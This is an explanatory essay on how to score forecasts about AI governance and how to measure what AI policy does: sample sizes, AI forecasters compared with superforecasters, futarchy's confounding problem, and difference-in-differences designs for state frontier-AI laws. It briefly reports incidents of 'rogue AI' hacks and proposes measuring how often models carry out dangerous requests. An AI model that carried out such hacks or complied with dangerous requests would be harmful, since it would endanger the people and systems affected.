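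The period included the first year of the pandemic, which made extrapolating from 2019 less reliable, but this affected the mechanical methods too. Teams did better if they used past data instead of theory or intuition alone, if they kept their statistical models simple, and if their members had published on the subject or entered forecasting tournaments before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A forecaster of AI governance should probably also start from a trend line, and depart from it only for a reason they can write down.

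The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters (skilled generalists) did about as well as subject experts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. With so few questions, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

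### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose each event on a long list has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When an event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, the better forecaster's score is higher by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The better forecaster's average advantage per question is

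(0.7 × 0.07) − (0.3 × 0.13) = 0.01

The advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, so luck is nine times as large as skill. Researchers usually want a 5% significance level, meaning that they would wrongly declare a difference between equally good forecasters only one time in 20. They also want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. The number of questions needed is then

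n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

After 20 questions, the worse forecaster is ahead 23% of the time, and after 100 questions, 12% of the time. Doubling the gap between the forecasts cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter, so about 165 would be enough if the second forecaster always said 50%. Rare events require more questions. The forecaster with the shortlist of ten bills would need about 920 to show a significant advantage over someone who always says 5%.

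Most people who comment on AI policy will never produce anywhere near this many scored forecasts. A pundit with 20 can show that they are willing to be tested, and perhaps that they aren't very bad at forecasting, but not that they are better than a rival.

### One election, many questions

The figure of 660 is for independent questions. Suppose instead that they come in groups of ten, and within each group the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they all depend on which party controls Congress. The number needed grows by a factor of

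1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

so the comparison that took 660 questions now takes about 2,440. Adding more questions to the same group soon stops helping. A hundred questions about AI bills that all depend on one election, again with a correlation of 0.3, carry about as much information as three independent ones.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) an average Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. The comparison covered 16 races decided on the same day. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. A general lean towards the Democrats would have produced the same three successes as careful study of each state, although Polymarket did better in Maine and Nebraska. Alaska was still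 undecided, and a Republican win there would have raised the scores to 0.108 and 0.130. That one result would have changed the superforecasters' average by more than the gap between them and the market.

### Ways to repeat a test

The simplest way to repeat a test is to ask the same question every year, such as "Will Congress pass a law this year that lets the government block an AI model?" The rule for judging the answer has to be written only once, and the record soon shows whether a forecaster keeps expecting a law that never comes. But an annual question yields only ten outcomes in a decade, and slower changes, such as those in Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year forecasts, can't yield even that many.

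Asking about many countries or American states gives results faster, but the outcomes are correlated because legislatures copy each other's bills and respond to the same scandals. If outcomes in the same year have a correlation of 0.3 and different years are independent, asking about 50 states in one year gives about as much information as three independent questions. Spreading the 50 questions over five years, with ten states in each, gives about as much as 13. The true figure for the five-year version would be lower, because a state that refuses to regulate AI in one year will probably refuse in the next, but spreading the questions over time still helps.

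A forecaster can also answer the same question at several thresholds. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that at least five states will pass an AI licensing law by 2030, 50% for at least ten and 10% for at least 20. If 12 states pass one, the three Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.01, for an average of 0.10. Using several thresholds gives more credit for a near miss than a single cut-off would, and it shows whether the forecaster expected 12 states or 40. The three answers are not independent tests, because the number of states that pass a law decides all of them.

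Repeating a tournament can also show how much of a victory was luck. Only one of the leading teams in the Forecasting Collaborative's first tournament was among the winners of the second. Some skill lasted, since teams that did well on a subject in the first tournament tended to do somewhat better on it in the second, but choosing forecasters because they won the first would probably have led to disappointing results.

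### Writing and resolving questions with AI

Writing hundreds of good questions takes a lot of work, and AI agents can now do most of it. FutureSearch's system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions from the texts and gave each one precise conditions. Other agents removed weak questions and duplicates, which left 1,499, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of 2025. The largest group, with 337 questions, was about regulation and policy. One was whether a British sentencing bill would become law by the end of the year.

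Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 where they disagreed. FutureSearch then paid an expert forecaster to check 100 answers by hand. Two were wrong, and two more belonged to questions that should have been cancelled. FutureSearch estimates from this sample that the system resolves 4.9% of questions incorrectly and that 3.9% of its questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The sample was small, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions in advance rejected a larger share, 12 (8%), as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

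An error rate of 5% does little harm when 29% of questions resolve Yes, as they did here, but errors matter more when Yes is rare. If 50 of 1,000 proposed laws pass and the system wrongly records a Yes for 1% of the rest, about one in six of the laws it records as passed will not have passed. The agents also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, such as an addition to a sanctions list, and much AI regulation will consist of equally obscure notices. A person should therefore check every Yes on a rare event, which is quick because there are few of them.

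The saving is still large. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so the 660 questions in the calculation above would take about 140 hours. But even a large set of questions can leave a modest improvement in doubt. FutureSearch tried breaking each of 500 questions into smaller ones before forecasting, and the average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the new method scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

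### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on standard questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test. Half of its questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting sites and include the site's current probability. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that the gap would close in late 2026.

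The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from forecasting sites. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human results had not been updated, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make them more accurate. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are fair.

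Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a more basic problem with the baseline, which is that an AI system can score well on questions from forecasting sites by copying the probability it sees there. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market's price on the day forecasts were due, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, were ahead, but luck alone would have put about that many ahead. The comparison is slightly harsh, because participants saw a price that was ten days older. But three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by submitting that older price unchanged.

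The superforecasters' result on these questions is based on only 57 outcomes. They beat the market by 0.017 Brier points, and Cassi beat it by 0.022. The uncertainty range around each figure is about 0.035 wide, so the difference is very weak evidence that Cassi forecasts better than the superforecasters.

Each season, Metaculus has professionals and bots answer the same new questions, so that the bots aren't compared with an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the top ten bots' scores against a team of ten professionals, where zero means the two were equal and a negative score means the professionals won.

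| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

By summer 2026 the remaining gap between the bots and the professionals was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Someone who had seen only the four seasons up to mid-2025 might have concluded that the bots were falling behind.

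AI forecasters can therefore supply cheap and competent probabilities for questions like "Will this bill pass by June?" They are less proven on conditional questions, which matter most to people who write policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Both humans and AI systems have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. A forecast of how governments will respond to AI will have the same error if it depends on how fast AI improves.

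## Testing whether a policy or faster AI caused the outcome

Suppose a minister forecasts that serious AI accidents will fall by a third within two years of a new testing law. Accidents then fall from 90 a year to 60, and the minister gets an excellent Brier score. The score would be just as good if the law had done nothing and companies had built better models. To credit the law, we need to know how many accidents there would have been without it, which researchers call the counterfactual.

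If accidents would have fallen to 60 anyway, the law had no effect. If they would have risen to 120 because more people were using AI, the law prevented half of them. The law may also have worked even if the minister's forecast was wrong. For example, if accidents rise from 90 to 100 but would have risen to 120 without the law, it prevented 20 accidents.

### Forecasts for a slow world and a rapid one

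Forecasters can estimate a counterfactual, although nobody can observe it. In the ninth wave of LEAP, experts answered the same questions about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. In the survey, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

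| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Global catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

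The Forecasting Research Institute summarises these figures as a roughly fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe and 52% higher cybercrime losses. In its introduction, the institute writes that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, so the figures do not establish that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk.

The difficulty is that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. Suppose, with invented figures, that cybercrime losses in 2031 depend on the speed of AI progress and on how strictly governments regulate AI:

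| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulation | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Loose regulation | $65 billion | $75 billion |

Rapid progress adds $10 billion under either kind of regulation. But suppose that loose regulation is also one of the things that make rapid progress possible, so a forecaster expects it in 80% of rapid worlds and only 24% of slow ones. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are then

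slow: (0.76 × 40) + (0.24 × 65) = 46

rapid: (0.20 × 50) + (0.80 × 75) = 70

These figures match LEAP's for 2031. Rapid progress causes only $10 billion of the $24 billion gap, and loose regulation causes the other $14 billion. A government that slowed AI down without changing its rules would save the $10 billion.

But if rapid progress loosens the rules, for example because AI companies become too rich for governments to resist, the whole $24 billion is an effect of speed. The two conditional forecasts are the same either way, so they can't show whether rapid progress loosens the rules.

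LEAP's figures for 2026 suggest that part of the gap is not an effect of speed. The experts answered almost halfway through 2026, yet they expected that year's losses to be $6 billion higher if progress by 2030 turns out to be rapid. AI progress in the remaining months could account for some of that difference, but a breakthrough in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026. Some experts probably treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign of conditions that already existed.

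The experts also gave causal reasons, for example that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt, so speed presumably explains some of the gap. A survey could estimate how much by asking respondents to fill in all four cells of a table like the one above, then comparing worlds with the same regulation but different speeds of progress. This would not account for wars, recessions or anything else the survey's writers forgot to hold constant.

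A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. Suppose one forecaster predicts losses of $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, while another predicts $70 billion either way. If progress is rapid and losses come to $70 billion, both forecasters were exactly right, even though they disagree about whether the speed of progress affects losses.

It is also possible that neither branch happens. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves about half for something in between. The survey actually asked what share of LEAP's panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The figures therefore aren't quite probabilities, and the panel's opinion would determine which scenario counts as having happened.

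### Betting on what a policy would do

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using conditional forecasts to run a government, a system he calls futarchy. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) describes how it would work. Voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators in betting markets estimate which policies would raise it. Hanson first wrote about such decision markets in 1999.

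In a decision market on AI policy, traders might buy a contract that pays a dollar if there is a serious AI accident in 2028, on condition that Congress passes a licensing law in 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the law, traders get their money back. A second market offers the same contract on condition that Congress doesn't pass the law. If the contract costs 30 cents in the first market and 11 cents in the second, the law seems to nearly triple the risk.

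Well-informed traders could arrive at exactly these prices for a law that *reduces* the risk by a fifth. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming near-miss early in 2027. After a near-miss, the chance of an accident in 2028 is 50% without the law and 40% with it. If there is no near-miss, it is 10% without the law and 8% with it. Congress passes the law 90% of the time after a near-miss and 10% of the time otherwise. Then

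chance of an accident if the law passes = (0.18 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.08) / 0.26 ≈ 30%

chance of an accident if it doesn't = (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.10) / 0.74 ≈ 11%

The law tends to pass when AI has already become dangerous, and the prices reflect that danger. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has argued it most forcefully, in *Futarchy’s fundamental flaw*. The markets estimate P(A|B), the probability of outcome A when we observe policy B, but someone choosing a policy needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if we bring B about.

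Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, even though politicians' reasons for acting would no longer matter. In his example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice. But suppose the truth about coin B will come out before the market closes. Someone who buys coin B at 90 cents makes 10 cents if it always lands heads, and gets a refund if it always lands tails, because nobody will flip it. Coin B is therefore worth buying at any price below a dollar.

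Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with play money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that coin B's price rose to 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He proposes using the prices from just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If the date of the decision is open, traders should also be able to bet on "wait". Bailey's market fits this account, since its prices were no longer misleading by the time it closed.

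A company board that votes at a fixed hour on whether to dismiss its chief executive could meet Hanson's conditions, but they would be hard to meet for a law on AI. Congress negotiates for months, and its members hear things in classified briefings that traders don't know. Prices in a market on an AI law are better treated as Dynomight recommends, like any other correlation. They are useful evidence, but not an estimate of what the law would do.

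Choosing the policy at random removes the problem, because near-misses and briefings can't affect a random choice. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that a market with proper incentives has to choose partly at random, so the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that the forecasters consider worse.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful version: randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be adopted, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. If 100 proposals succeed in the market, the lottery blocks about five, which differ from the other 95 only by chance. But bets on what happens when a proposal is blocked must pay out only if the lottery blocked it, so traders get their money back about 95% of the time. A trader who spots a ten-cent error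 in the price can expect to earn half a cent from it, which is hardly worth the effort.

A regulator might well choose at random which developers to inspect first, or which of its own offices get a new AI tool, but a parliament is unlikely to decide at random whether AI developers need a licence.

### Comparing places that adopt a rule at different times

When a lottery is impossible, researchers often compare places that adopted a rule with similar places that didn't. The standard method is called difference-in-differences. For example, state A might start requiring officials to review AI decisions on benefit claims, while state B doesn't.

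1. Count wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims before the rule. State A has 50 and state B has 40.
2. Count them again two years after the rule takes effect. State A has 35 and state B has 32.
3. Work out the change in each state. Refusals fell by 15 in A and by 8 in B.
4. Subtract B's change from A's. The estimated effect is (−15) − (−8) = −7, or seven fewer wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the rule's effect at 15. Comparing the two states only after the rule would have made the rule look harmful, because A still had more refusals than B. Difference-in-differences accounts for A's worse starting position and for anything that improved both states equally, such as better software.

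The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, refusals in A would have fallen by as much as they did in B. Researchers can't check this directly, because they can't observe A without the rule, but they can check whether refusals in the two states moved together in the years before it. If refusals in A were already falling faster, the estimated effect of the rule probably includes a decline that would have happened anyway.

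If several states adopt the rule in different years, researchers can compare each one with those that haven't adopted it yet. A scandal that hits every state in 2028 is then less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the rule. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies this staggered comparison to programmers at a company where a mandate prompted people to adopt AI tools. It compares each programmer's monthly output before and after adoption, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. It does not estimate a separate effect of the mandate.

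### Can the state laws on frontier AI serve as an experiment?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, which the laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act that December and later amended it to resemble California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The table draws on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

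| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
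| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The comparison has to be between companies. Even with the staggered dates, comparing California with Texas wouldn't show the laws' effects, because people in both states use the same models from the same companies. All three laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so smaller developers of frontier models can serve as the comparison group. They have to publish some information about new models and report incidents, but they don't need a safety framework or an audit.

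The audit is the best part of the laws to test, because it is a new duty with a start date still ahead. Its supporters presumably expect audited companies to follow their own safety plans more closely, and their models to become harder to misuse as a result. One could turn that into a prediction:

> Independent testers give every frontier model released from 2026 to 2029 the same set of dangerous requests. Between 2026–27 and 2028–29, the share of these requests that the models carry out will fall by at least ten percentage points more for large developers than for smaller ones.

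Suppose the share falls from 30% to 15% for large developers and from 40% to 35% for smaller ones. The estimated effect is (−15) − (−5) = −10 points, so the prediction just succeeds. If the share falls by 15 points in both groups, the prediction fails. That result counts against the claim that audits make models harder to misuse, even though the large developers' models have improved a lot. The requests have to be difficult enough to block that large developers' models carry out well over 10% of them at the start, because a share below 10% can't fall by ten points.

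The number of incidents that companies report under the laws would be a poor measure, although it would be easier to count. There are no reports from before the laws to compare with, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the safety reports as confidential. The definitions also leave out some serious events. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, which Scott Wiener considers a mistake.

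### Why the experiment may fail

Very few companies train frontier models. Suppose only four large developers and two smaller ones do. To check whether a gap between the groups could be luck, a researcher can calculate the gap for each of the 15 ways to divide the six companies into a group of four and a group of two. Even if the real division produces the largest gap, that would happen by chance one time in 15 (6.7%), so the study could not reach the usual 5% significance level. With seven large developers and three smaller ones, there are 120 possible divisions, which would be enough to reach it. Testing more models from the same six companies would help little, because one company's models tend to have similar safeguards.

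The same companies are also subject to every state's law. Latham & Watkins advise that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. The staggered dates therefore add rules for the same companies each year, without leaving a group of companies not yet covered to compare them with. New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's begin on the same day, so comparisons over time can't separate the effects of those two.

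Companies may change their conduct before a law requires it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before audits become compulsory. Suppose that without the law, large developers' models would have kept carrying out 40% of dangerous requests, but trial audits cut this to 30% in 2027 and compulsory audits cut it to 20% in 2028. Comparing 2028 with 2027 would show a drop of 10 percentage points, only half of the law's true effect of 20. Researchers can start the "before" period earlier, before the law looked likely to pass. However, a longer period leaves more room for other causes, and the companies may have acted even earlier because of California's law.

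Smaller developers may copy the audited companies' methods, which would narrow the gap between the groups even if audits work well. Others may grow past $500 million in revenue and leave the comparison group. Researchers should therefore assign each company to a group by its 2026 revenue and keep it there, even though a few companies' revenue will later cross the threshold.

The laws may change before 2029. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety rules in September after a series of incidents with rogue AI, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before. In November he announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. If those standards begin to apply to large developers in 2028, the study will measure the combined effect of the standards and the audits. State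 of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* describes a federal executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies that expect the task force to win have less reason to prepare for audits.

A law that governs local conduct would suit the method much better. If a dozen states passed laws in different years regulating how landlords use AI to choose tenants, researchers could compare thousands of landlords, most of them subject to only one state's law.

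### What researchers have measured so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a difference-in-differences estimate of a frontier-AI law's effects. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect.

The nearest study is about a company's policy. LinkedIn restricted the use of its Hong Kong members' data for training AI, and *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) compares firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore to estimate how the restriction affected hiring. This comparison is more promising than one between frontier developers because there are many firms and the restriction applied in only one of the two places. But it assumes that many firms recruit through LinkedIn, that the restriction made LinkedIn worse at matching candidates to jobs, and that nothing else changed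 in Hong Kong's labour market at the same time. The study examines each assumption separately, as a test of an AI law would also have to do.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effects of an Indian data law whose main provisions take effect in 2026 and 2027. Publishing the design before then makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison later. Researchers would compare Indian firms with similar firms in countries whose rules did not change. Because the law will start while AI is spreading through Indian companies, the comparison firms need to have adopted AI too, but without the regulation. Once the government decides which firms face stricter duties, researchers could also compare firms just above and just below the threshold for those duties.

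A researcher could run a similar test now on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies, but without earlier scores for comparison, we can't tell whether the commitments changed anything. Nine of the companies signed later than the first seven, so a researcher could use archived web pages to score all 16 in early 2023 and again just before the nine signed, then compare how much each group changed. The first seven were the leading companies of the time and may have been improving faster anyway, so the researcher would also need scores from 2022 to check for parallel trends.

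## Checking a proposed test in full: four hypotheses about institutions overloaded by AI

The example of the permit agency whose analysts can't keep up with AI-assisted applications comes from Orban's *Civilizational Metamaterials*. Orban goes further than most people who make large claims about AI and institutions, because he offers a formula, four hypotheses he calls falsifiable, and a plan for a 12-week trial in panels that review research grant applications. The proposal is specific enough to check line by line, and several of its faults appear only when you do the arithmetic.

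The title refers to engineered materials whose fine, repeating structure can block waves of certain frequencies. Orban hopes that institutions with regular checkpoints could block certain errors in a similar way.

### Why overloaded officials might wait

Orban's main claim is that AI produces decisions faster than people can verify them. He models an official who can approve an application unchecked, check it first, or wait. Let h be the chance that the application is honest, U the benefit of approving an honest one, L the loss from approving a false one, and C the cost of checking. The official can then expect

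approve unchecked: hU − (1 − h)L

check first: hU − C

wait: 0

Suppose U is 10, L is 30 and C is 6. If 90% of applications are honest, approving unchecked is worth 6 and checking first is worth 3, so the official approves. If AI helps reduce the honest share to 50%, the two values fall to −10 and −1, so waiting becomes the best choice. Orban calls the outcome when everyone waits the Freezing Equilibrium, and argues that officials could escape it by sharing the cost of checking.

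This account of the permit agency is plausible and implies that delays should grow as applications become less reliable, but only one of the four hypotheses is about delay.

### A formula for how errors spread

The formula describes a different danger, which is that one mistaken decision leads to others:

R = b(1 − p)(1 − t)(1 − gpt)

R is the average number of new errors that each error causes at the next step. The other symbols are:

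- b, the average number of later decisions that one decision affects
- p, the probability that a piece of information carries a cryptographic record of where it came from and how it has changed (its provenance)
- t, the probability that someone checking an error detects and stops it
- g, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the two safeguards interact

If b is 10, p and t are both 0.7, and g is 0.5, then

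R = 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.245) ≈ 0.68

When R is below 1, the number of errors shrinks toward zero. With R at 0.68, 100 errors fall to about 14 after five steps. If t is only 0.2, R rises to 2.23, and 100 errors grow to about 5,500 after five steps.

Orban does not derive the formula. He compares it to Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it. He says that data must justify the formula, but he has none so far.

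The formula has no term for how fast AI works or how long officials wait. An agency that has stopped making decisions passes on no errors, so it would count as healthy under the formula. AI can affect the result only indirectly, for instance by raising b or lowering t. Confirming the formula would therefore not confirm that AI makes institutions stop making decisions.

Another problem is that R becomes zero when p is 1, which means that no error can spread through fully documented information, however careless the checking. One of Orban's examples contradicts this. A grant application cites a university partnership that ended six months ago, and reviewers accept the claim because a research council validly signed the record. Orban's remedy is "context binding", which attaches a period, a place and a permitted use to each record so that software can reject an outdated one. But the trial would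 measure p as the share of content with a verifiable record, so it would still count the outdated partnership.

### The four hypotheses

- The cut-off hypothesis: strong safeguards will stop some kinds of error from ever travelling beyond a certain number of steps. Without safeguards, the distances will follow a power law, with a few errors travelling very far.
- The bottleneck hypothesis: AI will speed up work within units but cause delays between them, unless someone designs the handover between units.
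- The two-safeguards hypothesis: provenance and checking will bring R below 1 together in conditions where neither does so alone.
- The recovery hypothesis: after an institution withdraws the safeguards, recovery will take more than three times as long as adoption did.

Orban says in advance which part of his theory he would give up if a hypothesis failed, which few theorists do so clearly. If the cut-off or bottleneck hypothesis fails, the comparison with metamaterials is wrong, and if the two-safeguards hypothesis fails, the formula is wrong. He considers the recovery hypothesis the weakest of the ideas he borrows from physics.

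### The proposed trial

The trial would involve 20 government panels, each with 75 applications. Under the ordinary procedure, applicants submit PDFs, staff check eligibility by hand, and reviewers write unstructured reviews. The new procedure adds provenance fields, automated eligibility filters, blind review with a scoring guide, scores recorded before discussion, written reasons linked to the scoring guide, and random audits.

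Researchers would plant harmless false claims in fabricated applications in weeks 4, 8 and 12, and count how many steps each claim passes through before somebody stops it. The main outcome is the 95th percentile of that count, which only 5% of the claims exceed. Orban calculates that 20 panels give an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction.

Planting errors is the best idea in the design. The researchers know which claims are false, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a panel made a mistake, and no real applicant loses money. Orban also doesn't count faster decisions alone as success. If panels decide in 40 days on average instead of 60 but the 95th percentile rises from three steps to five, the trial has failed.

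Nobody appears to have run the trial. Orban's project page describes it as "proposed, not yet registered" and invites institutions to take part. The page also names a different main outcome, whether a panel's R crosses 1. Unless Orban chooses one outcome before the trial starts, he could later report whichever looks better.

Funders allow experiments of this kind. Researchers at KU Leuven registered a field experiment, *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (2025), before publishing results. The British Academy has used a lottery to choose among more than 2,000 applications that reviewers had judged good enough, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. The Volkswagen Foundation has been testing a system in which applicants review each other's proposals, as Stafford describes in *Distributed Peer Review*.

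Grant panels also face the kind of pressure that interests Orban. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose 60% in a year to 7,710, and the council expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI is probably only part of the reason. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the council had also raised the eligibility limit from seven years after the doctorate to ten.

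There is better evidence that applications have become harder to tell apart. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for a large EU fellowship scheme now score below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%. They link the change to AI-assisted writing, though they show only that the two trends coincide.

### Can the trial find a cut-off?

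Orban acknowledges that the pilot is too small to distinguish a true cut-off from errors dying out quickly. Suppose that ordinary good checking lets one error in 100 get past the supposed cut-off. If researchers plant one error per panel in each of the three rounds, they will have 60. Even if all 60 go to panels with the new safeguards, there is a 55% chance that none gets past, which would look like a true cut-off. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 planted errors.

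The prediction for ordinary panels has a different fault, which is that it doesn't follow from the formula. In standard models of this kind, a power law appears only when R is almost exactly 1. Suppose R is 2.4 and the number of new errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution. About 12% of planted errors would die out, mostly within a few steps, and the rest would spread until there were no more decisions to affect. Researchers would see two clusters of distances, one very short and one at the maximum, so the cut-off hypothesis would fail even though the formula was right.

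A grant panel may also have too few steps to distinguish a power law from exponential decay. If an application passes through five or six stages between submission and decision, an error can't travel further than that, and the two curves look much alike over such a short range.

### Two safeguards, with and without an interaction

The two-safeguards hypothesis needs a factorial trial, which tests every combination of two treatments. Here the combinations are neither safeguard, provenance alone, checking alone, and both. Orban relies on such a comparison to estimate g, but his trial gives panels either the whole package or none of it, so it can't show that one safeguard alone is insufficient.

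Even a factorial trial would not test the interaction if its only outcome were whether each group's R falls below 1. The table gives R when b is 10, a strong safeguard works 70% of the time, and a weak one works 20% of the time.

| Provenance | Checking | R with no interaction (g = 0) | R with full interaction (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 6.40 | 6.14 |
| Strong | Weak | 2.40 | 2.06 |
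| Weak | Strong | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Only the last row is below 1, and it is below 1 in both columns. Orban attributes the prediction to the interaction term, but here it comes true without one. Two filters that each stop most errors will often succeed together where one fails, because the second catches some of what the first misses.

The result also depends heavily on b. If b is 3, one strong safeguard is enough (R is 0.72 with no interaction), so the hypothesis fails even though the formula is right. If b is 15, R with both safeguards is 1.35 without an interaction and 0.69 with a full one, so the interaction decides the outcome. Orban explains how to measure p and t and how to estimate g, but not how to measure b, so a defender could always explain a failed trial by saying that b was too low or too high.

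The interaction term also seems to have the wrong sign. Orban argues that someone who can defeat the provenance system is more likely to defeat the checking too. This is plausible, since a good forger may fool both, but it makes joint failure more likely. If each safeguard misses 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both, and R is 0.9 when b is 10. Orban's formula lowers that 9% to 4.6% when g is 1, although correlated failures should raise it. If both safeguards always miss the same errors, 30% get past both and R is 3. R exceeds 1 once more than 10% get past both, which takes a correlation of only about 0.05 between the failures.

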